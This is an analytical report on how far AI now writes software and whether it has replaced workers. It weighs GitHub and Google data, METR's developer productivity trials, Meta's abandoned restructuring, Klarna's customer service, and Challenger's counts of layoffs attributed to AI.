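Pichai's figure for the share of Google's code written by AI had reached 75% by April 2026, and Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year. Both companies have huge AI budgets, and most of the world's programmers work elsewhere.

The widest measurement comes from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual activity report of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary whose website hosts much of the world's software. More than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) in September 2026 began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). GitHub counted 110 million of these agent-started requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that requests not started by an agent also grew, from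 about 90 million to somewhere near 160 million. That fits the idea that much of the AI's code comes on top of what people were already doing.

Nobody can convert this 40% into a share of lines of code. A pull request may contain three lines or 3,000, people may rewrite the agent's draft, and reviewers may reject it. But AI may also write most of a pull request that a programmer starts. GitHub also sells a coding assistant, Copilot, and announced new versions of it on the day the report came out (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

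Agents had a much smaller role in the open-source software that other programs depend on. AI World (2026) found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in a million important open-source repositories in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025. This count misses programmers who use AI without crediting it. Even so, the share across GitHub was already 17% two months earlier, which suggests that the maintainers of critical software have been slower to adopt agents. A study in *Science*, which Nolan cites, looked at the code itself and found that AI had written about 29% of the functions (small named blocks of code) in the Python programming language that American programmers put on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries.

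Surveys give higher numbers. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put AI's share of new code at 47%, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). In a survey of 200 American technology managers for the software company New Relic, two-thirds put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code at between 51% and 75%. But EconoTimes noted that these managers all worked at larger companies that already used AI for programming, and that their figures included code AI had "significantly refactored", or reorganised, as well as code it had written. Both surveys, like Sonar's, rely on people's impressions.

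### How the forecast did

The forecast of 90% by September 2025 was wrong by a wide margin if it meant all code. Google, which had better tools and more money than almost any other employer of programmers, reported a share of 50% that autumn. A year after the deadline, agents still started fewer than half of the pull requests on GitHub.

The forecast was probably also wrong for code at Anthropic by September 2025, but by much less. The best estimate is that AI wrote about half of merged lines. Some teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole may have come close if single-use scripts count. The prediction of "essentially all" code by March 2026 was also too early for Anthropic as a whole, since the measured share was still somewhere above 80% in May, although engineers such as Cherny had reached that level by then.

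Among the leading labs, the 90% claim is right or nearly right for Anthropic in late 2026. Google's figure rose by 25 percentage points between autumn 2025 and April 2026, and by extrapolation, even half that pace would bring it to 90% around the end of 2026. At OpenAI, almost all employees use coding agents and at least one researcher has stopped writing code. A very high share is therefore likely there, but this evidence is not enough to estimate a company-wide figure.

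## Does AI-written code mean fewer programmers?

In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. But he said "you need just as many software engineers," and perhaps more, because each one could now get more done (*Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

Three months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he made a much more alarming forecast, saying that within six to twelve months AI could handle "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. The IBTimes UK headline *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* goes further than his words, but some people in the industry read his forecast the same way. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, advised developers to start considering other ways to earn a living.

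The two statements are compatible, because the first assumes that people are still needed for the rest of the job, and the second assumes that they soon may not be.

### The rest of the job

Amodei also told Benioff that Anthropic's teams had become roughly ten times as productive. A tenfold gain would follow from AI writing 90% of the code only if engineers still wrote as much code by hand as before and did no other work.

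Suppose that an engineer spends 30% of the working week writing code and the rest on design, meetings, code review and finding out why something broke. AI then makes the coding ten times faster. Coding now takes 3% of the old total, so the same work takes 70% + 3% = 73% of the time. The engineer gets 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.37 times, as much done. In general:

output per engineer = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

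Here *s* is the share of time that coding used to take, and *k* is how many times faster coding has become. If *s* is 30%, even instant coding would multiply output by only 1.43. Anthropic's research staff later estimated their own gain at about fourfold. A tenfold speed-up in coding alone could produce that gain only if they used to spend 83% of their time coding. Otherwise, AI must also be saving them a lot of time on other tasks. That is possible, since agents can also run tests and track down bugs.

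Whether jobs then disappear depends on how much more software people want. For every 100 engineers in the first example, a 1.37-fold gain leaves work for the following number:

| Demand for software | Engineers needed |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 73 |
| up 20% | 88 |
| up 37% | 100 |
| doubled | 146 |

If engineers' pay were the only cost of software and companies passed on all the savings, the price would fall by 27%. Customers would then have to buy 37% more software to spend as much as before. The number of engineers would rise if they spent more than that and fall if they spent less. In practice, companies have other costs and may keep some of the savings as profit.

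Willison, the independent researcher and programmer, told NPR in October 2025 that AI might well write a high percentage of code, but that he thought this would take "the same or even more humans". His reason, quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), is that an engineer's job is to "deliver systems that solve problems", not to type.

### Meta's mid-level engineer

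In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". Fortune (2025) reported that he expected it to be very expensive to run at first. Later that month, he gave investors a similar forecast and called such an AI "potentially one of the most important innovations in history" (Fortune, 2025).

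An AI that can write code like a mid-level engineer can't necessarily replace one, and Zuckerberg could have meant either. A year later, though, Meta was planning as if AI could replace many people. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes Project OT, short for "Organisation Transformation", which he and his senior managers drew up in January 2026. AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by smaller groups of people. Executives considered shrinking many teams by up to 60% through two rounds of layoffs and transfers, in May and November.

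If a team loses 60% of its members, each remaining person has to produce 2.5 times as much to keep the team's output the same. By the formula above, even instant coding would make this possible only if the team had been spending at least 60% of its time writing code.

Meta's own figures suggest a much smaller gain. In early June its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in an internal post that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure were up 220% on a year earlier. New or upgraded features reaching users were up only 36%, according to TechSpot. If AI caused all of that 36% increase and the number of engineers hadn't changed, Meta could have shipped the previous year's number of features with about a quarter fewer engineers. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because an infrastructure change may make a system cheaper to run or more reliable without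 giving users anything new.

KIberblick's *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (2026) adds that major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40%, and the time employees spent fixing them rose 70%. AI-written code may not have caused all of this, since Meta was also reassigning engineers. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to labelling data for AI training, and that some of those engineers knew things about the systems that nobody else did.

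Zuckerberg called off planning for the November job cuts on the night of 19 May, hours before the first round. Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*). The subtitle of *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the reversal to AI that "wasn't good enough". That may be right, but Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Employees were in open revolt by then, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI.

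In June Zuckerberg told employees that Meta had made "mistakes" and that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, as IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026) reported. About three weeks later, eighteen months after the podcast, he told a staff meeting that AI agents had not advanced as quickly as Meta's leaders had expected, according to The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026).

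### The trial that found a slowdown

People who doubt that AI helps programmers often cite *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour to do 246 tasks. The developers chose the tasks from their projects' real work, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and each task was meant to take no more than about two hours.

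Before starting, the developers estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had spent.

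Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, splitting the work into more pieces or writing longer code couldn't make AI look better. Some earlier experiments found gains of 14–51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, all of which AI can inflate. Others measured time but used artificial exercises.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, so a task that needed 100 minutes without it would take 119 minutes on average. The developers had forecast 76 minutes, and even after finishing the study they estimated 80. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting about 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

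The study had so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The setting was also unusually hard for AI to help with, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects very well. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same developers.

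Willison suspected that inexperience with the tools was part of the problem, because 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. A quarter of all the participants were faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. That fits his theory that these tools take a long time to learn, although one developer isn't much evidence.

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, which agents have since overtaken. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between how much faster developers believed they were and their actual speed is more relevant today, because many companies still rely on asking staff how much time AI saves them.

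### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks and paid the developers $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 and said they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
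| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates point to a gain, but neither interval rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers now refused to do half of their work without AI. Some wouldn't take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

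This hides a gain. Suppose that AI saves 50% of the time on a third of tasks and 5% on the rest, and that all tasks are the same length. If developers don't submit the first group, for fear of having to do those tasks by hand, the trial will find a saving of 5%, when the average across all tasks is 20%.

The lower pay probably put people off too. Agents made it harder to measure how long tasks took, because a developer might work on something else while an agent was running. METR has been considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

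*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, tries to account for the missing people and tasks. It estimates a speed-up of 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high number. This suggests that the selection problem doesn't necessarily mask a very large gain among people like the participants. The reanalysis can't correct for developers who never signed up, who may be quite unlike those who did.

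### Faster, but how much more useful?

Other measurements in 2026 mostly show larger gains than METR's trials, but they measure different things. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much their work was worth to them or their team ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on how METR phrased the question.

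AI can make people faster without making them much more useful, because they may use it to build things they would never have bothered to build by hand, such as an interactive dashboard.

METR is wary of even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

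Researchers have also begun to estimate time savings from what people and agents produce. METR (2026) had an AI model estimate, from 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January, how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff spent on tasks where they used the agent. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the time savings, since it leaves out work done without the agent and includes work that nobody would have done by hand.

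Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It looked for days on which one of 41 core contributors completed work that would have taken an experienced engineer over 24 hours without AI. Such days made up 8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% was only about two days, so the rise from 1% in the last quarter of 2025 is better evidence of a change. Still, on three-quarters of the days in 2026, the contributors' output came to less than 12 hours of unaided work. They may also have done other work that isn't in the public code.

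A national survey in Denmark gives a much lower number. Software engineers there reported saving 6.5% of their time with AI, more than workers in any of the other ten professions surveyed. That would raise output by about 7%. The result was public by October 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

The time programmers save can also turn into work for somebody else. An Amazon engineer told NPR about redoing a complicated project by hand after a senior colleague tried to rush it through with AI and produced a "messy blob of code" that nobody understood. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains. Chen and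 Stratton also found a bottleneck in code review.

AI-written code gives engineers more to do in the short run, because somebody has to read it, but this may not last. If AI becomes good enough to review code without people, it will remove the review bottleneck and one of the main tasks engineers have left.

### The Davos forecast so far

Amodei's six-month deadline passed on 20 July 2026, and his twelve-month deadline is 20 January 2027. Six months was too short for the industry as a whole. Agents started only about 40% of pull requests on GitHub even in September, and Zuckerberg had just told staff at Meta, one of the world's richest software companies, that agents were behind schedule. With about six weeks left, the twelve-month prediction also looks almost certain to fail if it covers software engineers' work everywhere.

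The prediction could still come true at Anthropic, at least if it's enough for Claude to do most of its engineers' work. Claude writes most of the company's code, but Anthropic hasn't published how its engineers divide their time between coding and other work, or how much of that other work Claude has taken over.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October 2026 assessment, for which METR had unusual access to the company. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.) METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

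That would be a huge effect, but it doesn't measure what share of an engineer's job AI now does. Research also depends on chip supply and on which experiments people choose to run, so AI could do nearly all the engineering without making research ten times faster. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

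Amodei could also defend the forecast as one about what models can do, whether or not companies use them that way. That version is harder to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Hiring and vacancies

American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022. Hiring has fallen every year since. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, takes these numbers from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes.

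Vacancies look better, but they have stopped growing. Rachitsky also uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and were lower in November than in March.

Since January 2024, openings have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. That may be so, but the openings are counted worldwide and the hires only in America, so companies could be moving jobs abroad. They might also be leaving advertisements up for longer.

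The timing makes it hard to blame AI for most of the fall in hiring. If hires are down 17% since January 2024, they had already fallen to about 136,000 a year by then. This estimate is rough because the 17% and the annual total may not cover exactly the same period. But it implies that around four-fifths of the drop from the peak came more than a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, when most programmers who used AI had only autocomplete or a chatbot.

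Higher interest rates are a more likely cause of that early drop. The US central bank raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made it more expensive to fund startups and projects that wouldn't earn money for years. Many technology companies had also hired far more people during the pandemic than they needed. Agents doing the work can't explain Meta's earlier layoffs, which removed about a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023.

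These explanations fit the recent slowdown less well. Interest rates began to fall in September 2024, and by 2026 companies had had several years to correct their over-hiring. AI may be holding back demand for engineers now. Since the start of 2023, openings for engineers have grown by 43%, while openings for product managers, who decide what software should do, have grown by 56%. We would expect this if AI were taking over the coding but not the decisions. The gap isn't large, though, and openings for recruiters have almost quadrupled since mid-2023. Rachitsky thinks this might be an early sign that companies will hire more engineers soon.

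A fall in hiring also doesn't mean that fewer people work as programmers. If a company with 100 engineers loses 20 a year and replaces them all, it hires 20. If only 10 leave, it hires 10 and still has 100. People tend to stay in their jobs when new ones are hard to find, so hiring can halve while employment barely changes.

People trying to get their first job suffer either way. Michigan Public reported in October 2025 that the number of the most junior software engineers had already fallen. AI is a plausible reason, because agents are well suited to the small, clearly described tasks that companies used to give beginners. But a hiring freeze for any reason also shuts out newcomers while experienced staff keep their jobs, and telling the two causes apart requires payroll records that cover other occupations as well. Many engineers worry about who will review AI's code in the future, because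 today's reviewers learned to do it by spending years as juniors.

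## Did AI replace the workers whose jobs companies cut?

US employers blamed AI for 214,218 announced job cuts between 2023 and November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Fairly good evidence suggests that AI took over work people used to do at Klarna, and the company has stayed much smaller. For most other cuts, the only evidence is the employer's own explanation, and employers sometimes have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role.

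### Klarna

Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, raised the figure to 853 and told investors that the assistant had saved the company $60 million, Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported.

These two numbers are at least consistent with each other. If the $60 million is one year's saving, it comes to about $70,000 per agent. If it is Klarna's total saving since early 2024, it comes to roughly $45,000 per agent per year. Either amount is a plausible annual cost for a customer service worker, including supervision, software and a desk.

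Klarna's total workforce fell 47%, from about 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* attributes this to a hiring freeze and people leaving voluntarily, with AI doing the work of those who left. Customer Experience Dive says that Klarna also laid people off. Klarna used part of the savings to raise the remaining staff's average pay by nearly 60%.

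AI can't explain the whole fall. The count starts in 2022, more than a year before Klarna introduced the assistant, and in 2024 a spokesperson told Hogg that AI was not directly responsible for the drop up to then. The 853 agents' jobs may not be among the 2,620 that disappeared, because companies often pay contractors to answer their customers, and a contractor's staff aren't included in the client's headcount.

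Klarna's business has grown with fewer people. According to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), revenue rose 27% from a year earlier to $1.04 billion, and a $53 million loss became a $9 million profit. Operating costs rose only 16%, which Klarna attributed partly to "AI-enabled productivity gains". But by its adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs of Klarna's choosing, they rose 24%, almost as fast as revenue. The three-year trend is more impressive, with revenue nearly doubling while adjusted operating costs rose by about 36%. But much of the recent growth came from larger loans with longer repayment periods, and larger loans don't necessarily lead to more questions for customer service.

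It is harder to tell whether customer service got worse. Klarna had 120 million active customers in mid-2026, 8% more than a year earlier, so bad service can't have driven many customers away. But shoppers choose Klarna at the checkout, usually before they have needed its customer service.

Klarna decided that it still needed people and scaled back its plans to replace human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that the company had "overpivoted" to AI. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Siemiatkowski said in mid-2025 that people would serve VIP customers while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna has also been recruiting its own customers as agents who can log in when it needs them.

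Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing more work after the change of plan than before it, and the company's workforce was still about half its former size. These figures don't support the claim, often made by critics of AI layoffs, that the experiment failed. Klarna seems to have gone too far and then corrected part of the mistake.

### Salesforce, Block and Coinbase

Salesforce, a business software company, made one of the largest claims that AI had replaced workers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI had helped the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026).

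Salesforce's claim is clearer than most because it includes a specific department and its headcount before and after. It also promotes the AI agents that Salesforce sells for customer service. A department can shrink by 4,000 people without that many losing their jobs, because a company of Salesforce's size can move many of them to other teams.

Benioff's headcounts don't show how much of the work AI took over, because that also depends on how many requests customers sent. Suppose 9,000 people each resolved ten requests a day, or 90,000 in total. The remaining 5,000 can resolve 50,000. If customers still send 90,000 and AI resolves the other 40,000 equally well, it is doing the work of 4,000 people. If customers now send only 60,000, perhaps because the product has become easier to use or because they have given up asking, AI is doing the work of 1,000.

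Other companies have mainly described how they want to work in future. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 700 jobs in May 2026 as its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, set out plans for smaller, "AI-native" teams. Pinterest, Shopify and the payments company Block also tied their restructuring to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

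A plan to replace workers with AI may turn out well, but announcing it doesn't show that AI was already doing the work of the people who left. Meta, for example, planned its layoffs around AI agents that then fell behind schedule.

Monday.com, a project management software company, described its job cuts in two ways. McEachran (2026), in *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*, reports that the company attributed the loss of more than 600 jobs, a fifth of its workforce, to a "leaner" way of operating and an "AI-driven growth strategy". Its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, wrote in a LinkedIn memo that "this decision was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI". Both statements can be true if the company wanted to spend its money on different things, but they give readers very different impressions of AI's role in the cuts.

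The results of the latest plans to cut jobs won't be known for years. The household-products company Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. CFi.CN says that the company intends to do this through automation, and that the insurer Allstate also plans to cut staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. Over four years, enough people could retire or leave for Procter & Gamble to reach its target with few layoffs, or the company could drop the plan.

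### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

The most quoted number for AI job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announced. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, says the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments.

Challenger also sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave, and has had a separate category for AI since 2023. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) counted 112,713 AI-attributed cuts from January to July 2026, or 24% of the 477,033 cuts announced in those months. By the end of November, the AI total had reached 142,393, or 21% of all cuts.

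Whether a job cut is attributed to AI depends on what the employer says and how Challenger interprets it. Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger filed all of those cuts under AI. Challenger was more careful with Montefiore, a New York hospital system that eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. The software's maker advertises its AI tools, but Montefiore hadn't made clear which product it was using, so Challenger put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

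The July report lists one reason for each job cut, so its 25 categories add up to the total. But layoffs often have several causes. If a company says that sales are weak and that AI lets it manage with fewer people, someone has to choose between "Market/Economic Conditions" and "Artificial Intelligence".

AI's rank also depends on how finely Challenger divides the other reasons. AI led the list from January to July, followed by market and economic conditions with 90,075 cuts. But Challenger lists restructuring (57,476 cuts) and cost-cutting (34,702) separately. Together, these three reasons account for 182,253 cuts, far more than AI. "Restructuring" is vague, though, so some of those cuts may also have been due to AI.

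### Why the share jumped

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose from 4.5% in 2025 to 24% in the first seven months of 2026, but some of the increase has causes other than automation.

Employers announced far fewer job cuts for reasons other than AI, which raised AI's share of the total. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts for January to November at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. The 2025 total was unusually high because of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, which accounted for 293,753 of that year's cuts, according to the economics blog Econbrowser (2026). If the total for January to November had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up about 12% of it.

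Employers that used to speak vaguely about new technology may also now be naming AI. Challenger put 20,219 cuts in its "possibly AI" category in 2025, but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026, all of them the Montefiore nurses. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts raises the 2025 AI total from 54,836 to 75,055. The AI total for January to November 2026 is still nearly twice that, so this change in wording can't account for the whole increase.

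The monthly figures also vary widely. The totals below for August to October come from subtracting the other months from the year's total.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

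Companies attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026, more than in August, September, October and November combined. A few big companies announcing large layoffs would produce such a pattern, but a technology steadily taking over people's work probably would not.

November's total for job cuts attributed to AI probably includes multi-year plans. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, the most of any state. Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030 may make up most of both numbers, because Challenger records multi-year plans at the full announced figure. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. Together, the two industries' cuts slightly exceed the AI total for the month, so one or two long-term plans could account for most of that total.

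Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, thought November was different because the companies naming AI were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies" (quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). He may be right that the explanation is spreading to other industries. It had hardly reached some of them by July, when his firm had attributed only one health care announcement to AI, a cut of 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth company.

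### What the tally leaves out

A company may carry out only part of the job cuts it announces. According to CME Group, the count of announced cuts also doesn't separate cuts that will happen soon from those due later, or layoffs from jobs that disappear when someone leaves. Meta called off its planned November layoffs before announcing them. The count would have included them if Meta had announced them before calling them off.

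The tally also misses job losses that employers never announce. An American company that froze hiring and let people leave, as Klarna did, might never appear in it. AI may reduce employment mostly in this way, because attrition is cheaper than layoffs and attracts less attention. So the true number of jobs lost to AI could be higher than Challenger's figure or much lower.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analysis company Lightcast, said that there were stories of AI "replacing" workers en masse, but that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the Human Resources Director article that quotes her, also points out that Challenger records employers' reasons for job cuts and doesn't independently measure what caused each one.

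Her statement doesn't contradict the tally. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so 142,393 cuts come to fewer than one in a thousand. Even if AI caused them all, they would hardly show in national totals. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that economists at Goldman Sachs also think an "AI-driven layoff wave" has not yet appeared, though they expect AI to displace more people after 2027. Both are arguments against mass replacement, but neither shows whether AI replaced the support staff at Salesforce.

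Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in its February *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) on January's cuts that the size of AI's effect on layoffs was difficult to determine. Headlines that present the firm's tally as a count of workers replaced by AI go beyond what the firm says.

### Reasons to blame AI

In layoffs, "AI washing" means blaming AI for job cuts in which it played little or no part. An executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, has an obvious motive to do this, because shareholders would rather hear about a plan to grow with AI than about either problem. Andy Challenger says in the July report that naming AI "can win over investors", though it may put off staff and job applicants.

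In November 2025, Colvin (2025) wrote that chief executives were becoming bolder about replacing people with AI, and described a shift in what was "OK and even virtuous to say out loud". Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI*, suggests that executives also attribute layoffs to AI to encourage the remaining employees to start using it. Employees who believe that colleagues lost their jobs to AI have a strong incentive to look good at using it.

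AI can also lead to layoffs without doing anyone's work, because a company may cut jobs to pay for it. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people at an average cost of $150,000 each and wants to spend $15 million a year on AI. Cutting 100 jobs would cover that. The company can truthfully say that it cut those jobs because of AI, even if the software doesn't work yet and the remaining 900 people have to do all the work.

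Cutting jobs to pay for AI seems to be common among technology companies. Andy Challenger said in a statement quoted by CBS News (2026) that, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". *AI isn't killing jobs yet* (Brady, 2026) describes chief executives as using layoffs to fund a $2.5 trillion arms race. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios in May that layoffs can offset the cost of AI, and that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff. Not every such case is AI washing, since the spending on AI is real. But these workers lost their jobs because of a budget decision, and the company may need to hire again if the investment disappoints.

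Surveys of executives give another reason to doubt that AI has replaced many people. About 90% of executives say AI hasn't raised productivity at their companies, though some are cutting jobs anyway (Ma, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, August 2026). If AI had taken over much of a company's work, the company's output per employee should have risen. The large AI layoffs could still be concentrated at the companies of the other 10%. Some companies also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, which would not yet show up as higher productivity.

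### Reasons to deny it

By August 2026 some executives had become much more careful. Axios, in its review that month, contrasted the earlier statements by Klarna, Salesforce and Coinbase with three recent denials:

- Kruti Patel Goyal, who runs the online marketplace Etsy, said that its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", though AI was changing the skills Etsy needed.
- Jack Conte of Patreon, where fans pay artists and writers directly, said that a 20% reduction did not reflect a belief that AI could replace people. He also said that AI had "fundamentally transformed" how the company worked.
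- Amy Coleman, Microsoft's head of personnel, said that the 4,800 roles it had eliminated in July were "not being replaced by AI", but that AI was changing how work gets done.

An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company chose this wording deliberately, to acknowledge that it was not replacing people and that it needed new skills. That description may be accurate, but it is hard to test. If AI lets ten people do the work of twelve, an executive can say either that AI replaced two workers or that it changed the skills of the other ten.

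Public opinion is one reason for the caution. Axios cites a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 US adults, in which 61% believed AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people and 21% expected more. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 73% of those under 30 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. A company that boasts about replacing staff can expect trouble recruiting young people. In February, Axios' *Why CEOs' AI hype isn't landing with employees* (2026) had already warned that fear of losing jobs could turn AI into a divisive political issue.

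Saying that AI replaced workers can also have contractual consequences. The nurses' union at Montefiore says its new contract requires the hospital to meet with union leaders if it replaces workers with AI. An employer with such a contract has a good reason to call its software an ordinary update. Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words even more carefully as governments regulate AI, which would make its effect on jobs harder to track.

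Andy Challenger and Axios disagree about how executives' wording was changing. Axios saw executives retreating from claims about AI replacing workers. In the July report, published two weeks earlier, Challenger said that companies had swung from hedging to "aggressively citing" AI. Axios relied on a handful of well-known companies, while Challenger used a count that one month of large layoffs can dominate.

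The figures for the following months fit Axios's view better, at least until November. AI's share of announced cuts fell to 6% between August and October. This could mean that executives had stopped citing AI as a reason, that fewer companies were cutting jobs because of it, or that the big technology layoffs of the spring were over. Nobody can separate these explanations using the employers' own statements.

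Surveys about future cuts also disagree. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% of the chief executives of large American companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI, while 55% expected AI to make them hire more people and 36% expected no change. Two months later, the consulting firm Mercer found that 99% of 825 senior executives expected to reduce headcount within two years, according to McEachran.

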